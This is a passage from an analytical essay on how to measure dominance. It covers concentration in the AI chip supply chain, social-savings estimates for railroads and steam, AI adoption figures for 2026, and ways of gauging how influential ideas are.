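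The 83% most likely comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales quarter by quarter. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so a share calculated from it leaves out smaller ones. The companies mostly don't publish how many chips they sell, so the estimates combine company accounts with informed guesses. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Epoch AI divides the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report by estimated prices. For Google, it estimates what the company pays Broadcom, which handles production of its chips. For Amazon, it works mainly from the size of the company's data centres.

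Google and Amazon have used many of their chips themselves. The natural way to value such a chip is at what the company paid for it, while the value of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. You et al. report an estimate that Amazon's Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, while an Nvidia H100 sells for more than $20,000 and does only about one and a half times as much computing. Suppose customers bought 100 H100s at $20,000 each and Amazon made 150 Trainium2s for itself. The two groups would do the same amount of computing, so Nvidia's share of computing power would be 50% and the index would be 0.50. By value, Nvidia would have $2.0 million out of $2.6 million, or 77%, and the index would be 0.64.

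A share by value therefore partly reflects Nvidia's high prices. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at just over 60%, which implies an index of at least 0.36. This share covers all the chips in place, while the 83% covers one quarter's sales, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a market with either share would count as highly concentrated.

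Cen and colleagues searched for public documents about 36 developers of AI models, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the business ties mentioned in them, such as supply contracts, investments and partnerships. They calculated a company's share as its share of these ties. Each tie counts equally, regardless of the number of chips or amount of money involved, so a cloud company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia in a month adds one tie, as does a start-up that rents a few processors.

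This method almost guarantees a low index. Each tie joins two companies, so if the shares add up to 1, even a company involved in every tie would have a share of only half. With hundreds of partners sharing the other half, the index would be about 0.25. The index of 0.054 is still about forty times the 0.0014 that would result if all 740 companies in the hardware figures had the same number of ties. Computing and hardware was also the most concentrated part of the industry that Cen and colleagues measured, and they expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration.

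The 0.69 figure is a much better measure of Nvidia's hold on the chip market, though it may be somewhat too high. The 0.054 figure measures how widely business relationships are spread across the industry. Both would be of little use to a customer that Nvidia refused to supply, because it would need to know what else it could buy.

### What the other side would lose

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of dependence between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). By the late 1930s more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but they made up only one or two percent of German imports. Stopping the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, so Germany could get political concessions by threatening to stop it.

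Hirschman devised an early form of the concentration index to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Regulators now apply the index to all the sellers in a market, and used this way it no longer shows who depends on whom. For example, a seller with 60% of the world market may supply all of one customer's needs and none of another's.

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging system based in Belgium, largely because other banks use it. A state with legal authority over such a hub can gather information from its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks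 after an order from the European Union and pressure from the United States. A network that few other banks had joined would have been of little use to them as a replacement.

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have put this kind of power into a formal model. A country or firm that faces a threat compares how well off it is with access to a supplier and how well off it would be without, using the best alternatives it could find. It will give in to any demand that costs it less than the difference:

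power over the target = target's value with access − target's value when cut off

A state that can withdraw chips, loans and payment services together can demand more than separate suppliers of each could, because a target that refused would lose all three.

A standard formula from trade economics gives a sense of the sizes. Let ω be the share of a buyer's spending that goes to one supplier, and let σ, which is greater than 1, measure how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. If the supplier disappears, the cost of getting the same result is multiplied by:

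(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

With σ at 3, losing a supplier with a 50% share multiplies the cost by 1.4. Losing one with 90% multiplies it by 3.2, and losing one with 99% multiplies it by 10. Even a small alternative source can therefore take away much of a dominant supplier's power. Losing a supplier with 83% multiplies the cost by only 1.4 if σ is 6, but by about 35 if σ is 1.5. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices, so a sudden cut-off would raise the cost by more than it predicts.

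### Where AI supply is most concentrated

Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of AI supply, using figures available in July 2026. On the scale from 0 to 1, the main results are as follows:

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | one firm with 19% | 0.11 |
| Cloud computing | three firms with 63% | 0.14 |
| Chip design software | three firms with 74% | 0.20 |
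| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | one firm with about 57% | 0.42 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC with 90% | 0.81 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML with 100% | 1.00 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China with 99% | 0.98 |

The AI supply chain generally becomes more concentrated upstream, from the finished model towards the raw materials. Akimitsu points out that public debate about competition in AI is mostly about the models, which are the least concentrated stage.

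Some of this pattern comes from the choice of data. The figure for models is based on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Its users are already choosing among suppliers, and its data omit the many people who use ChatGPT directly. For AI processors, Akimitsu gives no index, only an 86% share for the leading firm. That share implies an index of at least 0.74, far above the figure for memory, so the rise is less smooth than the table suggests.

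The unit also changes partway down, from firms to countries. China has more than one refiner, so counting them separately would lower the index. If Akimitsu also treats countries as the suppliers of AI models, the index for models rises to about 0.55, because nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese. But the index still ranges from 0.11 to 1.00 across the stages for which Akimitsu counts firms, so the change of unit cannot explain the whole pattern.

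Counting China as one seller of gallium is reasonable, because its government can stop all the exporters at once. The government began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

The higher price did little harm in itself. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only 0.1%. A chip maker could pay ten times as much without much trouble, but it cannot make the chip without gallium. The mark-up is therefore a poor guide to chokepoints, because a supplier may charge an ordinary price and still be able to close its customers' factories by withholding supply.

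Geology explains little of China's position. China holds about 1% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refiners process about a third of the world's aluminium ore but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to one assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing ore streams could yield five times as much gallium and related metal as the world now produces. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Other countries could end their dependence on Chinese gallium by adding equipment to existing plants, whereas a new mine for some other mineral can take a decade or more.

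### How far a chokepoint reaches

Nvidia has most of the market for AI processors, but it cannot make them without memory from one of three firms and packaging by TSMC, which needs ASML's machines. Any of these companies could badly damage the others by refusing to deal with them, but would also lose much of its own business. ASML's monopoly gives it little say over which AI systems people build or what they do with them.

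A company that sells chips also doesn't control how buyers use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, thanks to chips it designed itself. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds, which fits Epoch AI's estimate only if Meta and Oracle together owned less than 5%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that three of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation.

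High prices and the fear of being cut off both encourage customers to look for substitutes. Google and Amazon have begun to sell their own chips to others. An investment analyst in Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026) said this change "came on us relatively fast". Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Nvidia was still growing quickly, so its market share could fall for some time before its sales did. In August analysts expected it to report quarterly revenue of $92 billion, nearly twice as much as a year earlier and more than any of its competitors earns in a full year.

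A government may also decide how a company's market position is used. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese customer. After American pressure, it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. In April 2025, American export controls stopped AMD from selling one of its AI chips in China, which cost the company about $800 million in one quarter. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market before American sanctions. More recently, the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% and Huawei's at nearly 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The United States used Chinese buyers' dependence on Nvidia for its own purposes, while Nvidia lost market share and Huawei gained customers it might otherwise have struggled to win.

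## How widely a technology is used and what would be lost without it

Yudkowsky's claim that computer mice took over the world refers to how many people use them. A firm's market share can't measure this, because dozens of firms make mice and none of them has to be large. One can instead judge the technology itself, either by counting its users or by estimating how much worse off people would be without it. These methods can rank technologies in opposite orders. Almost every office uses paper clips but could manage with staples. Few people need heart surgery in any one year, but those who do have no good substitute. Wide use does not by itself show that anyone is in control.

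### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land that farmers had planted with hybrid seed. It rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again, along an S-shaped curve:

share of adopters at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the share that eventually adopts, b is the speed of adoption, and a moves the curve earlier or later. The curve works well for hybrid corn, because a field either has it or doesn't, but badly for telephones, because a country with one exchange in its capital counts as having adopted the telephone just as a country with one in every house does. Economists therefore separate the extensive margin (how many have adopted) from the intensive margin (how much the adopters use it).

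*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to measure how intensively countries use a technology, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries.

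Plotting a technology's use in each country relative to the size of the economy, on a logarithmic scale, gives curves with nearly the same shape everywhere, steep at first and then flatter. Later arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. The bend in the curve helps distinguish the two effects. If a country's curve is still flattening quickly, the technology must have arrived recently, and any difference in height that recent arrival can't explain is a difference in intensity.

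The results for seven of the technologies, averaged over all countries with usable data, are:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Intensity (Western countries = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
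| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The lag averaged 42 years across all 25 technologies. Newer technologies arrived sooner everywhere, and the lag shortened fastest in poor countries, so the gap in arrival dates narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Comin and Mestieri say that non-Western countries use a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. This probably understates the gap, because the average behind it seems to include Western countries, which score 100% by definition. Leaving them out gives about 36%.

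The measure adjusts for the size of each economy, so a poor country doesn't score badly just for being poor. Differences in use per person are much wider. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that adoption varies between countries about five times as much as income per person does.

A technology can arrive in a country with a single purchase, but heavy use depends on many other things. Lorries need roads, buyers need credit, and an established industry may persuade the government to restrict a competing technology. Comin and Mestieri mention these factors without ranking them. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. They estimate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of this increase. They attribute much of the widening in the nineteenth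 century to technologies arriving later outside the West, and the widening in the twentieth to less intensive use there.

These estimates depend on the assumption that the curves bend in the same way everywhere, and only 65% of the country-technology pairs gave a plausible and precise result. The World Intellectual Property Organization has since repeated the exercise with newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo cover 31 of them in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and find an average lag of 41 years. They also find that developing countries have caught up in the use of mobile networks. They estimate that the intensity of 4G use in developing countries is 135% of the level in advanced ones.

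That last result is weaker than it looks, because the network data count everyone within range of a signal. A farmer near a 4G mast who can't afford a phone counts as much as someone who watches videos all day. In the same study, average intensity for mobile phones themselves and for the internet is only 43% and 44% of the advanced level. Network coverage has spread quickly, but there is little evidence that use has evened out.

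### The cost of doing the same work another way

How heavily a technology is used doesn't show how much it matters, as the economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out in 1962. If railroads had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, they would have taken all the traffic, and the United States would have gained almost nothing. In *Social savings*, a review of the research that followed, Leunig (2010) thinks the basic point still stands.

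Fogel's alternative was to estimate what it would cost to do the same work without the technology. The extra cost is the social saving, which economists usually express as a share of national income:

social saving = (unit cost without it − unit cost with it) × quantity / national income

Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 million. Its railways carry 4,000 million ton-miles of freight a year (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile) at 1 cent each, or $40 million. Moving the same freight by canal would cost 2 cents a ton-mile, or $80 million, so the social saving is $40 million, or 4% of national income. If there were no canals and the freight had to go by horse-drawn wagon at 10 cents a ton-mile, it would cost $400 million and the social saving would be 36%, even though the railways and their traffic are the same in both cases.

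These figures are too high if people would have sent less freight at the higher price. If shippers halve their traffic whenever the price doubles, users gain $28 million (40 × ln(2)) when the alternative is canals. When the alternative is wagons, they gain $92 million (40 × ln(10)), about a quarter of the social saving. The exaggeration is therefore greatest for the technologies that cut costs most. Fogel knew his method overstated the gain. He wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable, and a small upper limit was enough for that.

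### Could America have managed without railroads?

Fogel studied the United States in 1890. For farm produce shipped between regions, he estimated that the social saving from railroads was about 1% of national income if the alternative was water transport, and more than a third if the only alternative was wagons. For shorter journeys within regions, he allowed for some adaptation by studying the terrain and identifying 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth digging without railroads. He concluded that the social saving on all freight was at most 4.7% of gross national product (GNP), little more than one year's growth at the time.

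Fogel's figure was hard to reconcile with the views of historians who had written that the influence of railroads could hardly be overemphasised, or with that of the economist Walt Rostow, who had called them decisive in starting America's sustained growth. Albert Fishlow, who studied the same railroads independently, thought the true figure for 1890 was at least 10%. He also found that in 1859 only 8% of the saving came from the trunk lines, though they carried a large part of the traffic. Trunk lines often ran where boats already offered a good service, while the most valuable lines replaced wagons.

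Differences between countries follow a similar pattern. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) lists freight estimates of 4.1% for England and Wales in 1865 and 31.5% for Mexico in 1910. England had canals and coastal shipping, while Mexican freight would mostly have gone by road. The studies use different dates and assumptions, so small differences between their estimates mean little, but this one is probably too large to be explained by method alone.

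Later researchers replaced Fogel's hypothetical freight bills with the actual growth of American counties. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used the results to work out each county's market access. In simplified form:

market access = sum over all other counties of (population / trade cost^θ)

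Trade cost is the price of goods on delivery divided by their price at the farm or factory, so a trade cost of 1.25 means freight adds 25% to the price. The exponent θ measures how sharply trade falls as trade costs rise. If θ is 8, a railroad that cuts the trade cost of reaching a city from 1.25 to 1.10 makes that city count for 2.8 times as much.

Railroad companies tended to build where they expected growth, so simply comparing counties with and without track would be misleading. Market access helps because it also changes when someone builds a line hundreds of miles away. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that extra canals would have recovered little of the loss. Land value reflects many years of future income, so comparing this estimate with Fogel's requires converting it to a yearly loss. That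 loss is 3.2% of GNP, only slightly more than the 2.7% that Fogel's method gives for farm produce.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, then found reason to think both figures were too low. Social savings count only the extra cost of transport, which is correct if every other firm is already producing the right amount. In the manufacturing census, firms spent on average only 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of sales, which suggests that high mark-ups or scarce credit kept them too small. When such a firm loses its railroad and cuts output by $100, it frees only $80 of labour and materials for other uses, and the economy loses the remaining $20. They put this additional loss at 5.5%. Adding Fogel's 2.7% gives 8.2%, three times the original estimate.

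They also estimate a loss of 27%, but that allows the American population to shrink until the remaining workers are as well off as they were with railroads. Much of that loss comes from the country having fewer people, so it isn't comparable with Fogel's figure. They estimate that the railroads kept only 7% of their social return, compared with Nordhaus's average of 2.2% for innovators.

About 8% seems a better estimate for the United States than Fogel's, though it still leaves out most of what passengers gained. Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, found that passenger railways in England and Wales had a social saving of 14% of national income by 1912, mostly from time saved. The gain was 6% after allowing for journeys that people would not have made without the railways.

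All these figures describe a country that never had railways and had decades to adapt. Fogel's canals would have taken years to dig, so if every American train had stopped at once in 1890, cities could have run short of food and coal long before the canals were ready. A technology can therefore have a modest social saving and still be very dangerous to lose suddenly, much like the chokepoints in chip supply.

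### Steam's slow start

James Watt's steam engine, which he patented in 1769, had a small estimated social saving in Britain in 1800, despite its reputation for changing the world. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann made the estimate in 1978. According to Leunig's review, all steam engines together were worth about 0.2% of national income, and Watt's improvements accounted for about half of that. If the economy was growing by 1% a year, Britain without steam engines would have reached the same income about ten weeks later.

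*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) traces steam's contribution to growth up to 1910. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and even then steam engines were only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water power from a good river. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's needed 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth needed 2. High pressure required stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s.

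Crafts found that steam contributed most to productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when railways were also spreading. He estimated the delay after Watt's steam engine at about 80 years in a working paper and about a hundred in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. This is partly because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines.

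These results surprised people because the usual story was that the steam engine came at the start of the industrial revolution and caused it. But the main inventions in textile machinery first ran on other kinds of power, so the cotton industry could have grown for some time without steam. Economists had also lowered their estimates of productivity growth, which left much less growth to attribute to steam. Older figures showed productivity growth jumping to 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, while the newer ones show only about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1830.

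Steam became important later, despite the low figure for 1800. Britain had few engines then, and as their number grew it would have run out of suitable rivers to replace them. Crafts calculates that the fall in the cost of steam power between 1870 and 1910 alone saved 1.84% of national income. Better engines may also have helped factories to move into cities and work on a larger scale, a benefit that Crafts does not try to measure. A social savings estimate made in 1800 would have been accurate for that year but a very poor guide to steam's later value.

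Less famous changes sometimes score higher than famous ones. Leunig reports an estimate that turnpike trusts, which improved English roads and charged tolls, were worth at least 1.65% of national income in 1815. Leunig also roughly calculates that Ford's production line, which cut the price of the Model T from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916, was worth about 1% of American national income within seven years. Steam took much longer to reach that level.

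### Old technologies and general purpose technologies

The historian David Edgerton argues in *From innovation to use* (1999) that historians of technology have mostly studied innovation and confused it with the technology people used. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he adds that use alone doesn't make a technology significant, and that one has to compare it with the best available alternative. This is close to Fogel's reasoning, but Edgerton applies it to war and domestic life as well as to national income.

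Shapin explains in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, a review of Edgerton's book, that old and new technologies exist side by side and that a technology's significance is different from its novelty. The German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks but moved most of its supplies and guns with horses, so a list of 1930s inventions would leave out the animals it depended on. Edgerton's approach also makes it harder to say that any one device dominated an era, because people usually have several ways to do a job. But it gives no single number for benefits as different as a faster journey and a safer birth, so it is better for correcting exaggerated claims than for ranking technologies.

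Economists call the few inventions that eventually affect most of the economy general purpose technologies. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Crafts uses a definition by Richard Lipsey and colleagues with four tests. The technology must have plenty of room for improvement at first, eventually come into wide use, and have many different uses, which rules out the zip fastener. It must also have strong complementarities, meaning that other things become more valuable when people combine them with it or redesign them around it. Factory owners, for example, gained most from electricity after they stopped driving every machine from one central shaft and rearranged their buildings around separate motors. Electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

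Steam met the definition's requirement for improvement long before it met the requirement for many uses. In 1870, almost half of British steam power was still in mining and cotton, and farming hardly used it. The definition sets no minimum number of industries or amount of growth, and because it includes the word "eventually", nobody can apply it with confidence to a young technology. It is more useful for explaining why a large effect may take decades than for deciding whether a technology already dominates.

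### AI use in late 2026

AI has gained users extremely fast. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, about one person in seven worldwide. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added, because many people use both and a monthly count includes people a weekly count would miss. Someone who asked a single question also counts as much as someone who works with a chatbot all day.

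Measures of AI use at work depend on whether they count firms or workers. Fortune reported in December that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and that the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. These results are compatible. If one firm has 5,000 workers and 99 others have five each, and only the large one adopts AI, then 1% of firms use it but 91% of workers are employed by a firm that does. Some people also use AI at work without their employer's knowledge, and others use it inside ordinary software without realising.

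The 53% figure roughly measures how widely AI is used, and the 16% figure how intensively. AI arrived about as quickly as the internet did, but it's too early to know whether poor countries will use it as intensively as rich ones, and we can't tell from worldwide totals.

AI is clearly improving, as a general purpose technology must, and it already has many uses. Whether firms have reorganised around it is less clear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. That could mean that AI is of limited value to them, that competition has passed the gains on to customers, or that firms are still fitting AI into their old ways of working, as factories once attached electric motors to their existing central shafts.

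No one has yet properly estimated AI's social saving. The nearest estimate is probably Fan and Nguyen's, which values the working time that AI saves worldwide at about 2.5% of world GDP. A true social saving would subtract the cost of running AI. The estimate also has the same weakness as Fogel's, because people use AI for many tasks they would not have paid anyone to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this problem by asking users how much money they would accept to go without AI, though their survey misses much of the gain at work. Its total is between 0.5% and 0.6% of American GDP, or less than 0.1% after stevenc81's corrections. These estimates are too far apart to say whether AI is already worth more than steam was in 1800, and even a reliable figure for 2026 would be a poor guide to AI's value in 2040.

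The user counts also don't show that people depend on a particular company. If ChatGPT closed, most of its users could move to Gemini or Claude within a day and would lose little apart from their saved conversations. They would lose much more if all such systems disappeared at once. The social saving of AI as a whole could therefore be very large even if the social saving of any one product is close to zero.

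## The lasting influence of ideas

People usually know when they are using a technology, but they can act on an idea without knowing who first had it. John Maynard Keynes ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) by claiming that the ideas of economists and political philosophers, right or wrong, have more power than most people realise, and that "the world is ruled by little else". He wrote that practical men who believe no intellectual has influenced them are usually "the slaves of some defunct economist".

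Keynes did not explain how to check this, but two of his other claims help. He thought people exaggerate the power of vested interests compared with the slow advance of ideas. He also thought that few people take up new theories after 25 or 30, so the ideas that officials apply are seldom the latest ones. A test would therefore have to separate the effects of ideas from those of interests and allow a delay of several decades. Asking people where they got their opinions wouldn't work, because on Keynes's account they don't know. A better test would compare groups with similar interests but different exposure to an idea, and see whether they still behaved differently long afterwards. Economists have run tests of roughly this kind on trust and religious hatred. Most attempts to rank thinkers have instead measured their fame, which is much easier to count.

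### Measuring fame

Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015), in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, started from nearly a million people with Wikipedia articles and kept the 11,341 whose articles existed in more than 25 languages in May 2013. They gave each person a score:

popularity index = ln(L) + ln(L*) + log₄(A) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

L is the number of languages with an article, A is the number of years since the person's birth, and v is the number of page views outside the English edition. CV measures how much the page views fluctuate, so a short burst of attention counts for less. L* adjusts the number of languages to give less weight to those in which hardly anyone reads the article. It is 4 if readers divide evenly among four languages, but only about 1.2 if 97% of them use one language and 1% use each of the other three. People born less than 70 years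 ago lose up to ten points, to offset Wikipedia's bias towards the present.

How long ago a person was born strongly affects their score in this formula. Aristotle scored 31.99 and Newton 30.29, even though Newton had articles in more languages (191 versus 152). About 1.35 of that 1.70-point gap comes from Aristotle's earlier birth. Nine of the ten highest scores went to people born before the year 500, including Plato, Jesus and Confucius, and the other went to Leonardo da Vinci.

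Counting languages alone gives stranger results. Among people born between 1900 and 1950, Hebe Camargo, a Brazilian television presenter, came first with articles in 157 languages, ahead of Nelson Mandela with 133. A few keen editors writing short articles in many languages could produce such a count. Camargo is not in the full index's top ten for the period.

The rankings have also changed a lot between editions. In *Fame and Influence Across Five Millennia*, the blogger yiqinfu (2021) lists a 2020 edition with Muhammad first, Genghis Khan second and Aristotle seventh. Plato, Jesus and Confucius had dropped out of the top ten, and Donald Trump was 17th, just ahead of Bach and Einstein. The ancient philosophers are unlikely to have lost that much influence in seven years. Business people are poorly represented in every period. Of the 5,100 people yiqinfu examined (the 100 most famous born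 in each decade since 1500), only 39 were in business, of whom Bill Gates ranked highest.

Yu and colleagues checked their index against sporting records. Race results explained 68% of the variation in Formula One drivers' scores, and a similar comparison for tennis players gave 63%. The match was much weaker for people known for their ideas. Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* ranks artists and scientists by their place in printed reference works. His scores shared only 12% of their variation with the popularity index and 18% with the simple count of languages. Ramirez and Hagen (2018) found that another internet measure, the number of search engine results, correlates poorly with people's own judgements of who is famous.

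Even a perfect measure of fame would be a poor measure of influence, because influence depends on what people do, whether or not they know whose idea they are using. Nobody knows who first wrote a symbol for zero, so that person can't appear in any ranking, yet everyone who does arithmetic uses the idea. Keynes's defunct economist may be in the same position. Marilyn Monroe had articles in 143 languages, but few people live differently because of anything she thought. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that biographies miss the work of firms and teams. A fame index also can't show whether someone else would have had the same idea a year later.

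### Significance, persistence and contingency

The philosophers MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to include that last question. They consider some feature of the world, such as a belief or a custom, and an event that helped to bring it about. Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts, given the event. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to each, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Then:

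significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

Significance is the value per year during the extra time. Contingency is the fraction of the feature's lifetime that depends on the event, from 0 (it would have lasted just as long anyway) to 1 (it would never have existed). Multiplying the three gives:

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

This is true by definition, since T and ΔT cancel out. It is useful because people often have some idea of each factor but no idea of the total.

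MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a feature that would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would exist only in the second and third periods without the event, but exists in all four with it. Persistence is therefore 4 and contingency is 2/4. The two extra periods add 1 + 8 = 9, so significance is 9/2, and the product of all three is 9.

The framework can give famous ideas surprisingly low scores. Charles Darwin is one of the best-known scientists in history, but Alfred Russel Wallace had also worked out natural selection by 1858, the year before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Suppose that natural selection is worth 100 points a year, that people will go on using it for 1,000 years, and that without Darwin it would have caught on ten years later. Darwin's contingency is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and his contribution is:

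100 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 points

Suppose the QWERTY keyboard is worth only 10 points a year and lasts 200 years, but nobody else would have chosen exactly that arrangement of letters. Its contingency is then 1, and its designer's contribution is 10 × 200 × 1 = 2,000 points, twice Darwin's.

Most people would reject that ranking, which results from how the example describes the two features. Without QWERTY, typists would have learned some other layout and their lives would have been much the same. If the feature is described as "a standard keyboard layout", its contingency falls almost to zero. Darwin's contingency score rises if the feature is the particular evidence and argument in his book, which Wallace would not have written. Anyone who uses the framework has to choose a description before calculating anything, and a careless choice can decide the answer. One safeguard is to compare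 the feature with its likely replacement, as Fogel did with railroads.

The basic version also fails when an event makes an idea more widespread without making it last longer, because ΔT is then zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this in an alternative version that defines significance as V/T and contingency as ΔV/V. In their four-period example, the factors become 15/4, 4 and 9/15, and the product is still 9. The alternative suits questions of dominance better, because the founder of a large movement may have changed how many people hold a belief more than how long the belief survives. Measuring dominance would also require replacing value with some measure of reach, since a harmful idea can dominate as easily as a good one.

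### How often do several people have the same idea?

Contingency depends on what would have happened otherwise, so evidence about it is always indirect. The best evidence comes from cases where several people reached the same result independently. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist. In a passage quoted by Kevin Kelly (2010), they name five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway, and ask whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once there were railways and electric motors.

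In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He collected more than 260 cases, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. On this view, a discovery with only one author needs a special explanation, usually that the others stopped when they saw the result in print. One of Merton's more plausible arguments, according to Brooke, is that scientists would have little reason to worry so much about being first if they did not expect rivals.

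Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that the theory of multiple discoveries was itself a multiple discovery, since dozens of writers had arrived at it independently, including Macaulay, Comte and Engels. But he was more cautious than some of his followers about calling discoveries inevitable. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. If only a few people had been working on the problem, the discovery might have come much later.

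Multiples can be common even when many possible discoveries are never made. If each possible discovery attracts many researchers, each with a small independent chance of success, and on average one of them succeeds, then about 37% of possible discoveries will be made by one researcher, 26% by two or more, and 37% by nobody. Roughly four in ten of the discoveries that are made will then be multiples, but a list of them can't show how many others were missed.

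This uncertainty can greatly raise an originator's expected contingency. Suppose an idea will last 1,000 years and has no known co-discoverer. If there is a 95% chance that someone else would have had it ten years later and a 5% chance that nobody ever would, the originator adds 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 60 years on average. That is six times the figure if a ten-year delay were certain, and about 50 of the 60 years come from the 5% chance that nobody else would have had the idea.

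Merton also distinguished making a discovery from getting others to accept it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results independently. Mendel is famous, but genetics might have developed on almost the same schedule without him. Multiple discovery can also help an idea spread, because scientists who overlook one announcement may notice another.

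Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists. Others would eventually have made each of the genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all. Someone who made thirty discoveries, each ten years before anyone else would have, may have mattered more than any one of them suggests.

All this evidence comes from science and technology, where the facts limit which answers will work. Two chemists working separately can discover the same element because it exists. Separate societies have no similar reason to arrive at the same scripture or national holidays, so the influence of the founders of religions and political movements is probably more contingent than that of scientists. It's hard to be sure, because another prophet might have met the same need with different words.

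### Two attempts to detect influence across centuries

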